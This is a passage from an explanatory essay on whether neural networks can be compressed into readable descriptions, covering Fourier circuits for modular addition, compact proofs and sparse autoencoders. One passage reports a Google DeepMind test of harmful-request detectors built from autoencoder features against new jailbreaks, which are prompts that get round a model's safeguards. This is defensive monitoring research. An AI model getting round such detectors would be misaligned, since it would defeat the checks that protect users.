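These gigabytes are a lower limit on the compressed size only if the model is full of content with no regularity, and ordinary text is highly regular. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to rely on general patterns. The requential codes described earlier needed only about one bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight. The 8-billion-weight model was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per weight, so it probably holds more information per weight,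 but nobody has measured how full it is.

### Facts and skills

How far the weights can be compressed depends on what the compressed model has to keep. Storing a founding year that could fall anywhere in the last five centuries takes about 9 bits, and the model can't work out the year by reasoning. But the rules of addition apply to any number of sums, so a model that learns them doesn't need to store each answer.

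In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li tested whether the two kinds of content behave differently. Li's benchmark has 1,400 factual questions, from well-known to very obscure, on subjects such as founding years and the work of little-known researchers. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size.

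Li then compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to see whether newer models recall facts more accurately than older ones of the same size. One estimate, known as the "densing law", is that the number of weights needed for a given level of general ability halves every 3.5 months. If factual recall had followed this trend, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the increase isn't distinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends heavily on reasoning, accuracy at a fixed size rose by about two percentage points a month.

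The study has a single author, who works at a company, Pine AI, and the choice of questions may have favoured the result. Li used six models of increasing size to grade the difficulty of the questions and dropped those that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong, which strengthens the link between size and score. SimpleQA, a factual test that other researchers designed, shows the same flat trend, but Li had scores on it for only ten models. The study can also show only that developers hadn't found a way to store facts more efficiently in those three years, not that it's impossible.

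If the result holds, it supports half of the third premise. Facts like those about balloons take up room in the weights, and better training hasn't reduced the room they need. The other half, that the network's way of using those facts is equally incompressible, has less support. Developers keep fitting the same skills into fewer weights, so older models used far more weights than the skills required. But even the smaller models have billions of weights, so they don't provide a description that a person could follow.

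### Short files that nobody can read

Large models can be compressed several-fold before they lose much performance, but they are still far too long to read. At 3,000 characters a page, a model compressed to 3.6 gigabytes would fill 1.2 million pages.

Small networks can be compressed into compact descriptions, but this doesn't make them easier to understand. The smallest MNIST network that Lotfi and colleagues produced takes 0.38 kilobytes, about as many characters as a short paragraph, and they can guarantee with 95% confidence that it misreads fewer than 12% of digits. The file stores rounded positions along random directions, each of which shifts many weights at once. To learn how the network recognises a 7, someone would have to unpack the file and study the full set of weights.

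## Compressing what a network computes

A file of weights, however well compressed, describes one particular set of numbers. Many other sets compute exactly the same function, so a description of the function can leave out whatever distinguishes these sets from one another.

### Many weights, one function

Swapping the two hidden units in the exclusive-or network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the outputs, because the output unit adds up its inputs and the order of a sum doesn't matter. A layer of 512 hidden units has 512! possible orders, or about 2^3,875. ReLU units also allow the rescaling described earlier, with a separate factor for each unit, so the layer's weights include 512 scaling factors that have no effect on any output.

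These symmetries are very numerous, but exploiting them saves little space. If each of the 512 units has 128 inputs and 128 outputs, the layer has about 131,000 weights, which take 4.2 million bits at 32 bits each. A code that ignored the order of the units would save 3,875 bits, or less than 0.1%. Fixing every unit's scale would save another 0.4%. Any large saving has to come from regularities in what the network computes.

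Such savings would be easy to find in a network without nonlinear functions, since all its layers would reduce to one. ReLUs prevent this. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) therefore consider nonlinear layers the main obstacle to compressing small transformers.

### What a description of a function has to specify

A description of a function is well defined only for a stated range of inputs. The exclusive-or rule covers four inputs, but the network also produces outputs for inputs the rule doesn't cover, such as (0.3, 7). For a language model, it matters greatly whether a description has to cover only ordinary English or every possible string of characters.

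The allowed error matters as much. Consider a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. For each of the 12,769 possible pairs, it scores all 113 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score. The nine-character expression `(a+b)%113` is enough if the description only has to give the answers, but a description that has to give the scores must reproduce 1.4 million numbers. The time available for using the description also matters, as the exhaustive search in Go showed.

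Even with all this settled, a description of the function may not describe the network that computes it. To test whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, a program can sort the list and check the result, or look for duplicates by counting. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers by hand for four sorting methods and two counting methods, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. They then compared the networks' internal representations on a scale from 0 (different methods) to 1 (indistinguishable). The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between the sorting and counting methods.

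Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) name the two standards in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the network, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. By the behavioural standard, `(a+b)%113` perfectly describes a network that accurately adds modulo 113, but it doesn't show what the weights do.

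### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked for an account of such a network that would meet both standards. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU units to add numbers modulo 113. Its dimensions imply about 226,000 weights. The training set contained 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these, but it began to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. This kind of delayed generalisation is called grokking.

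The network stores 128 numbers for each of the 113 possible inputs. Nanda and colleagues rewrote this table as a sum of waves, using a Fourier transform. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had any appreciable strength, and later parts of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network uses the Clock method described earlier, with one circle for each frequency, so the score for a possible answer c is approximately

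score(c) ≈ Σ α_k · cos(w_k(a + b − c)), with w_k = 2πk/113

The sum runs over the five frequencies, and α_k is the strength of the wave at frequency k. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from the highest-scoring wrong one. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because each step is 14/113 of a cycle and eight steps make 112/113, almost a full cycle. With all five frequencies at strength 1, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 2.6.

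Ten numbers, the five frequencies and five strengths, account for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on test pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The weights have the same structure. The table of weights from the 512 ReLU units to the 113 answers has 57,856 entries, but ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its size. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

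The account of the weights also explained why the network improved suddenly during training. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies and found that the circuit for addition formed gradually, while the network was still failing on new pairs. The sudden improvement came later, as weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers. Lillicrap and Kording expected people to understand networks through their training, but here researchers understood the training better after they had worked out the weights.

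### Inside the ReLU layer

Nanda and colleagues described what enters the ReLU layer and what leaves it, but not how 512 units turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues worked this out for networks of the Pizza type, which add modulo 59. In these networks the layer receives waves in half the angle, (a + b)/2, and has to produce waves in the full angle. The explanation is an integral, taken over φ from −π to π, with the frequency k in radians:

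∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

A computer can estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, and each ReLU unit in effect supplies one rectangle. The unit's phase φ sets the rectangle's position, and the unit's weights set its width. Because the units' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, the sum is within 3% to 5% of the true integral.

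Yip and colleagues found those percentages by trying every input. Using only their account of the layer, they proved upper bounds on the error of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They don't fully understand how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel, so these bounds are much higher than the true error.

They also found that most units carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, a mechanism that earlier work on Pizza networks had missed. This wave helps when the two inputs lie near opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza method fails. The scores of their main network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (98% of the variation against 86%). Across 151 networks trained from different seeds, most had three to five key frequencies, spread roughly evenly over the possible values. Someone who knew the training recipe could therefore expect a few frequencies,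 but would have to look at the weights to learn which ones. The account requires every unit to have the same main frequency in its input and its output, which was true of 100 of the 151 networks.

A short description of what a network computes can be hard to find when its inputs are ordered the wrong way. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested that their method was different from the one for addition and less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of waves used to analyze the networks. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Multiplying 2 by 6, which are 3² and 3³, means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, or 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the multiplying network turns out to use only a few frequencies,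 as the addition network does, and it multiplies by adding exponents.

### Proving that a network is accurate

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to show that it is accurate without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, from different seeds, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has a single attention head, no ReLU layer and 8,320 weights, calculated from its dimensions. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly.

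The attention part of the network gives each of the four numbers a score, which rises steadily with the number's size and hardly depends on anything else, including position. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one would. If the two largest numbers are 41 and 40, they receive about 77% and 23% of the attention, but if they are 41 and 30, the 41 receives practically all of it. The copying part then raises the output score of whatever number the network attends to. This works for all numbers except those below roughly 7, and only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. A third part connects the last number directly to the output and has almost no effect.

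Each proof in the study combines a theorem with a calculation. The theorem states that, for any weights, a certain calculation gives a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. Carrying out the calculation on one network's weights then proves a minimum accuracy for that network. The theorem is short, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs, including these three:

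| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 0.999 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 0.702 | 2^13 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding at all.

The number of cases in the cubic proof scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴. Fewer cases are needed because attention takes a weighted average of what the network copies from each position. To cover the input (12, 30, 50, 20), the proof only has to check simpler inputs that keep 50 as the largest number and 20 as the last, such as (12, 12, 50, 20) and (30, 30, 50, 20). Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all the simpler inputs, it is right on the original. If it fails on any of them, they count the original as an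 error, even though the network may get it right. Such cases explain much of the drop from 0.999 to 0.953.

The sub-cubic proof also uses the finding that larger numbers get more attention. Any number well below the largest gets little attention, so Gross and colleagues treat all such numbers together and assume the most harmful one is present. The number of cases then grows only with the square of the number of possible values (64 here), but the worst-case assumptions lower the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 percentage points.

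Gross and colleagues recovered part of this loss with a better way of adding worst cases. Suppose one part of a score is 0 when the largest number is 20 and 10 when it is 21, while another part is 10 when the largest number is 20 and 0 when it is 21. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0, as though the largest number could be 20 and 21 at once. They avoided much of this error by moving the second part's average for each number into the first part before taking the minimums. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of only 0.349.

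The last column of the table counts the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the structure that the proof assumes. Brute force needs 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. The sub-cubic proof needs about 8,200, almost exactly the number of weights. By this count, the explanation is far shorter than a table of inputs and outputs, but no shorter than the list of weights.

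### Why unexplained noise loosens the bound

The attention scores show the main difficulty. The scores for all pairs of numbers form a 64-by-64 table, in which one simple pattern, a steady rise with size, is about 620 times as strong as the next. The network computes this table by multiplying four smaller tables, each made up of a simple pattern and a small, irregular remainder. Gross and colleagues replaced each of the four with its simple pattern and assumed that the remainders combine in the most harmful way. The possible error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

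Irregular errors mostly cancel. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but someone who can't show why the signs should differ has to allow for 100. Multiplying out the tables would show how far the errors cancel, but a short proof is meant to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-understandable explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, part of a network is incompressible for the purpose of proof, even where the part responsible for its performance is simple. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens.

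In deep networks the problem gets worse with every layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the possible error after layer l as

e_l ≤ K_l · e_(l−1) + t_l

K_l is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference in its input, and t_l is the error that the explanation of that layer introduces. If every K_l is 2 and every t_l is 0.01, the bound after twelve layers is about 41, or 4,095 times the error from a single layer.

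The method has worked on some other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies it to tasks that generalise modular addition, such as finding the combined effect of two successive shuffles. Two research teams had published contradictory explanations of the same network. A more detailed account led to proofs that gave useful guarantees for a majority of the trained networks, so the method can help choose between rival explanations.

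In all this work, researchers had to construct the proofs for each task by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to automate this for a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. It uses a *crosscoder*, a second network that learns to describe the model's activations in many layers at once, as combinations of a few features from a shared list. The largest errors came from features that act on the same ReLU unit together. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the features' combined effect on a unit. Penalising such overlaps in training raised this share to 80% but increased the crosscoder's errors in reproducing the activations by about 20%. The resulting bounds are useful for a single ReLU layer but still too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model.

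### Which length matters

These results leave it unclear what an explanation should be shorter than. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argues in his online notes, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that his colleagues worry too early about the trade-off between an explanation's length and its accuracy. He says he is confused about how OpenAI's language model GPT-4 can talk, much as a 17th-century scholar would be confused by a moving Toyota Corolla. The scholar needs a basic understanding of combustion engines, not a blueprint of every plate and cable. Bushnaq would like to sketch a program that talks and write it without any training. Lillicrap and Kording set nearly the same test for their "intermediate language".

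One commenter doubts that an illuminating sketch exists, and guesses that there may be a short one that would disappoint and an extremely complicated one that would be illuminating to anyone who managed to understand all of it. Another would settle for the principles, perhaps with a program that talks in a toy language. A third suggests starting with models that write children's stories, but someone replies that translating even one of these into ordinary code would probably produce tens to hundreds of megabytes of tangled instructions. One of the models under discussion has 21 million weights, which take up 42 megabytes at 16 bits each, so the translation might well be longer than the weights.

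A researcher who worked on *Compact Proofs* argues, against Bushnaq, that the thing to compress is the full record of running the network on every example in its training data, not the list of weights. For the model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that record would contain about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, a third as many as training the model. The researcher adds that the scholar, after learning about sparks and burning petrol, could follow a frame-by-frame account of the moving car and would eventually accept that such a machine can work. The remaining task would be to hold the whole explanation in mind at once.

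The full record is the right comparison for someone who wants a guarantee, because a list of weights doesn't show what the network will do until somebody runs it. That comparison is less useful to someone like the scholar. People learn how the networks of Gross and colleagues work from one sentence, "the network attends to the largest number and copies it," not from reading two million arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues report that their proofs led to no new kind of insight, and they had worked out the mechanism with ordinary methods before they wrote the proofs.

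*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, gives a reason such disputes are hard to settle. Scientists call an explanation simple if it involves few entities, if it takes few bits to state, or if a short program can generate it, and these standards can rank the same explanations differently. Counting entities is especially ambiguous, since the adding network could count as five frequencies or as 512 ReLU units. The paper considers compact proofs promising because they take into account many of the qualities of a good explanation. But it also recommends searching for general laws of neural networks, which is closer to what Bushnaq wants.

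### Why these are the easiest cases

The adding network is a counterexample to any claim that a trained network can be compactly described only by how it was trained. Gradient descent produced the weights and nobody designed the method they implement, but that method can be described in a few lines. The description also passes Lillicrap and Kording's own test, because a programmer who has read about the five frequencies could write a working adder without training anything.

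But their argument was about competence in a complicated world, and these tasks have none of its arbitrary detail. Adding two numbers and finding the largest of four both have one-line rules, which the researchers knew before they examined the network, so they could guess what kind of mechanism to look for and check every guess against all possible inputs. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for predicting the next word of a text. Sun and Toneva point out that for complex tasks, it is often unclear how to propose a plausible candidate. Most detailed analyses of circuits concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026).

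The successes are therefore good evidence that some networks' ways of computing have short summaries, contrary to one half of the third premise. They can't show how a network combines a method with a large store of unrelated facts, because the adding and maximum-finding networks had no such facts to learn.

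## Sparse features as short descriptions of activity

Large language models store many unrelated facts but need only a few of them for any one piece of text. A description of a network's activity on a single input might therefore be short even if no short description of the whole network exists. Researchers try to write such descriptions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, simpler network that turns a model's activations into a short list of features.

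### From activations to features

The autoencoder converts the activations into features and then tries to rebuild the activations from them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the list of activations at one layer of the model for one token. The first line is the *encoder*, which computes z, a list with one strength for each feature, most of which should be zero. The second line is the *decoder*. Its table W_dec is the *dictionary*, which holds one direction for each feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get x̂, the *reconstruction*. The two b terms are biases.

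Take the earlier example of superposition, in which three features share two neurons. Suppose their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the activations are (2, 0). An encoder that uses the same three directions computes 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns the negative sums into 0. The list is therefore "first feature, strength 2", which the decoder turns back into (2, 0). In practice nobody knows the directions beforehand. The autoencoder has to find them from the activations alone, by minimising the loss

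L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the strengths, multiplied by a setting λ that controls how strongly training favours short lists. This penalty also makes the remaining strengths too small. Gao and colleagues avoid this by replacing the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps only the k largest strengths.

People work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it. One GPT-4 feature in OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) activates on phrases about people or things being flawed. Many others activate with no clear pattern.

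### How many bits the list takes

To send the list, Alice names the active features and gives their strengths. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k features from a dictionary of n, so with b bits per strength the list takes

log₂ C(n, k) + kb bits

Consider a dictionary of 16 million features for a layer with 4,096 activations, where 100 features are active on each token:

| Item | Size |
|---|---|
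| Names of the 100 active features | 1,868 bits |
| Their strengths, at 8 bits each | 800 bits |
| Whole list | About 2,700 bits |
| The 4,096 activations, at 16 bits each | 65,536 bits |
| The dictionary, at 16 bits per number | 131 gigabytes |

The list is about 25 times shorter than the activations (12 times if the activations are also stored at 8 bits each), though it doesn't reproduce them exactly. Bob also needs the dictionary, but only once. The list saves about 63,000 bits per token, so the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after some 17 million tokens, which is very little text by the standards of language models.

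Sparse features shorten the description of a model's activity on each input, but not the description of the model itself. A model with 8 billion weights may well have 4,096 activations at each layer. All its weights together take 16 gigabytes, and the dictionary for just one layer takes about eight times as much.

If Bob already has the model, Alice can describe a single input in fewer bits by sending him the text instead of the feature list. The text takes at most about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000, and Bob can use it to compute every activation exactly. The longer feature list is worth sending only if people can read it.

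In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) make readability a separate requirement, which they call *independent additivity*. A reader must be able to understand each feature without knowing which others are active, so that explaining the whole list only requires putting together the explanations of its entries. Otherwise the reader would have to consider combinations of features, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has more than 300 million pairs.

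### How large the dictionary should be

Given that requirement, Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the autoencoder as a two-part code. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, they prefer the one with the shortest description. They use a slightly looser formula for the length of the list, k(b + log₂ n). A public autoencoder for the small language model GPT-2 has n = 25,000 features, of which about k = 65 are active on each token. At b = 7 bits per strength, the list takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 bits for GPT-2's 768 activations at the same precision. The list accounts for 93% of the variation in the activations.

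A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active features for the same accuracy, but naming each feature takes more bits. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one entry would be active for each text, the fewest possible. But naming that entry would take about 2,000 bits by the same formula, and the name would give no information about the text's parts. Choosing dictionaries by sparsity and accuracy alone pushes researchers toward this extreme.

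To see what their criterion favours, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes on handwritten digits. The largest dictionaries contained features that looked like whole digits from the data, and the smallest contained dots and fragments. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging because the criterion is defined without reference to strokes or human readers. But handwritten digits are much simpler than a language model's activations.

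*Med-SegLens* (2026) also found that a dictionary of intermediate size worked best, in this case for a network that outlines structures in medical images. It compared dictionaries with 8, 16 and 32 times as many features as there were activations. The smallest had broad, mixed features, while the largest split features up and had many that never activated. Neither result gives a general rule, because the best size depends on the data and on how much error is acceptable.

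*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* proposes setting a minimum faithfulness first, then looking for the simplest explanation that meets it. An ordinary two-part code lets a shorter model make up for a worse fit, which is sensible when the data are noisy. A trained network has no such noise, because researchers know its computation exactly. They still have to decide how faithful an explanation must be.

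### What the reconstruction leaves out

One way to judge the reconstruction error is to replace the model's real activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse its predictions become. Gao and colleagues did this with a dictionary of 16 million features for one late layer of GPT-4. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation.

The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the rise in loss from using the dictionary's reconstruction with the rise from setting every activation in the layer to zero. Zeroing the layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Both figures describe the same rise in loss. Loss falls slowly as training computation grows, so a small rise can undo a lot of training. Much of what a model learns late in training presumably concerns uncommon cases, which AI Frontiers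 warned a summary would miss.

OpenAI suggests that covering a leading model completely might take billions or even trillions of features. In the example above, if 100 features were still active, going from 16 million features to a trillion would lengthen the list only from about 2,700 to 4,300 bits, but the dictionary would grow from 131 gigabytes to 8 petabytes. The description of one input can stay short because the dictionary holds the detail. The dictionary's size fits Lillicrap and Kording's view that knowledge of a complicated world takes up a lot of space.

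More features may not be enough either. Gao and colleagues fitted their results with curves in which some error remains however large the dictionary becomes. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise with no structure.

One defence of the method is that researchers have expected a single dictionary to cover too much. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that broad training data force an autoencoder to use its limited number of features for common, generic patterns. When they trained autoencoders only on medical text, the reconstructions improved. Such autoencoders are useful for studying a medical application, but they are more accurate because they describe less of what the model does.

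### Features that split

As dictionaries grow, broad features tend to split into narrower ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention an autoencoder with dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. A narrow feature can also displace a broad one. For instance, a feature for words that begin with L may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. A reader who trusted the list of active features would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

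Description length gives a reason to accept some feature splits and reject others. Suppose 10% of tokens are in French, 10% are in legal documents, and the two properties are independent, so 1% of tokens have both. A dictionary with one feature for each property needs an average of 0.94 bits per token to state which are present. A split dictionary, with separate features for "French only", "legal only" and "French and legal", needs 0.95 bits. But it has slightly fewer active features per token on average, 0.19 instead of 0.20, so counting only active features would favour the split. If the two properties usually occur together, on 9% of all tokens, the extra feature does shorten the description, because the split dictionary needs 0.60 bits instead of 0.94.

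In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trace much of the splitting to the assumption that every feature is a single direction. A curve in a picture can have any orientation, so representing curves takes at least a plane. An autoencoder limited to single directions needs many features, one for each narrow band of angles. Fel and colleagues instead group directions into blocks, and each block is active or inactive as a whole.

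Grouping directions into blocks also reduces the bits needed to specify which ones are active. Specifying 32 active directions out of 32,768 takes about 362 bits. If the directions come in blocks of four, specifying 8 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 89. Fel and colleagues added the bits for the strengths, for correcting the error down to an agreed level, and for a share of the dictionary. For the vision model DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four directions were best. Even when blocks could use 16 dimensions, they used only about three on average.

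In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, one block covered curves at all orientations, which earlier researchers had divided among many neurons and features. Fel and colleagues conclude that this splitting comes from the autoencoder rather than the network. The evidence is good for properties that vary continuously, such as angle or lighting, but it comes from vision models, and it is less clear that blocks would help with the dozens of features for "P".

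In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also report less splitting when they divide up the weights of a small language model instead of its activations.

### Dictionaries that depend on the seed

If a second training run produces a different dictionary, it is hard to treat either one as a record of the model's own features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. For Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, only 30% of the 131,000 features in one dictionary had a close counterpart in the other. They also trained autoencoders with nine different seeds on a smaller model, and about 35% of the features appeared in just one of the nine dictionaries. Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error but overlap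 less with one another.

Many of the unmatched features still had clear meanings, so Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of what the model "truly" uses.

The most detailed reply comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and counted how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of the others or almost none.

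Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which mostly responded to rare word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The individual unstable features differed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the activations every time, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from features that recurred across runs, and these reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary dictionaries.

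This makes the seed problem less serious, at least for a small model and a dictionary an eighth the size of the one for Llama. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that several sparse lists can represent the same activations equally well, even when the dictionary is fixed.

Reappearing in every run also doesn't prove that a feature is real, and the true features of a real model aren't known, so they can't be used to check. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for 71% of the variation, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the best, TopK, found 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly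 all the rare ones.

In a second test, on real language models, Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest. These versions scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well explanations of the features predicted when they would activate, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing specific facts in the model. High scores on these measures are therefore not enough to establish that a dictionary has found the model's own features. But the test doesn't show that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones, because these versions were still partly trained. In one, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which let training determine up to 36% of its squared length.

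### Tests on practical tasks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of autoencoders that didn't depend on knowing the true features. They reasoned that if autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few features should work well in unfamiliar situations. They built detectors for harmful requests and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

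The baseline was a *linear probe*, a single weighted sum of all the activations, fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

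Linear probes fitted to the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on the new jailbreaks than probes fitted to the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded information that mattered for the task. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, which would explain why the autoencoder didn't find one, but it wouldn't explain this loss of information.

The DeepMind team lowered the priority of research on improving autoencoders, citing similarly disappointing results elsewhere. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that even where autoencoders looked promising, such as in spotting poor-quality data, simpler methods gave similar results. The DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) described a wider move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work that the team can check against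 practical tasks.

Defenders point out that these tests favour the probe, because someone who already knows what to look for, and has labelled examples of it, hardly needs a dictionary. A dictionary may be more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what a model has learned. Smith and colleagues found autoencoders helpful in this way when features revealed accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, and they still expect autoencoders to help in exploring puzzling failures. The blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the loss of interest an overcorrection, and Kantamneni's team allows in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that some future version may be useful. For now, a readable list has been useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by other means.

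### Are features the missing language?

A dictionary of features falls far short of Lillicrap and Kording's "intermediate language", since nobody could use it to write a working network without training. It lists things that one layer represents, but not how earlier layers compute them or what later layers do with them. OpenAI acknowledges that both questions remain after the features are found. At best, the dictionary supplies the terms of such a language. Other methods, including transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of just its activations, are meant to help describe how features are computed and used.

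Even the vocabulary is far too large to learn. If each of the 16 million features in a dictionary had an accurate ten-word label, the labels would total 160 million words, or about 1,600 long novels. The labels for the 100 features active on one token would fill about two pages.

Features can give a compact, partial account of what a model represents at one layer on one input. A two-page account is short enough to read, and it is more than anyone could offer in 2019, when Lillicrap and Kording wrote that they could only point to a network's weights. But the account depends on a very long dictionary of features. That dictionary leaves out part of what the model uses, and its entries would be somewhat different if researchers trained it again.

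## Circuits and components in the weights

Researchers have tried to explain how a model's weights compute and use its features by imitating the model with simpler parts, training new models whose weights are easier to follow, and dividing an ordinary model's weights into pieces.

These methods apply to transformers, which keep a running list of activations, called the *residual stream*, for every token. Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternately read from this list and add their results to it. Attention layers move information from one token to another, while MLP layers consist of ordinary units and work on one token at a time.

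### Tracing the answer to one prompt

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to trace how a language model arrives at its next token on a single prompt. They use a *cross-layer transcoder*, which imitates all the MLP layers together. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

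a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l · x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ W_dec,k→l · a_k, summed over layers k from 1 to l

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l is the list of feature strengths, and ŷ_l is the approximation of the layer's output. JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. Training uses the same kind of loss as for a sparse autoencoder and leaves about a hundred features active per token.

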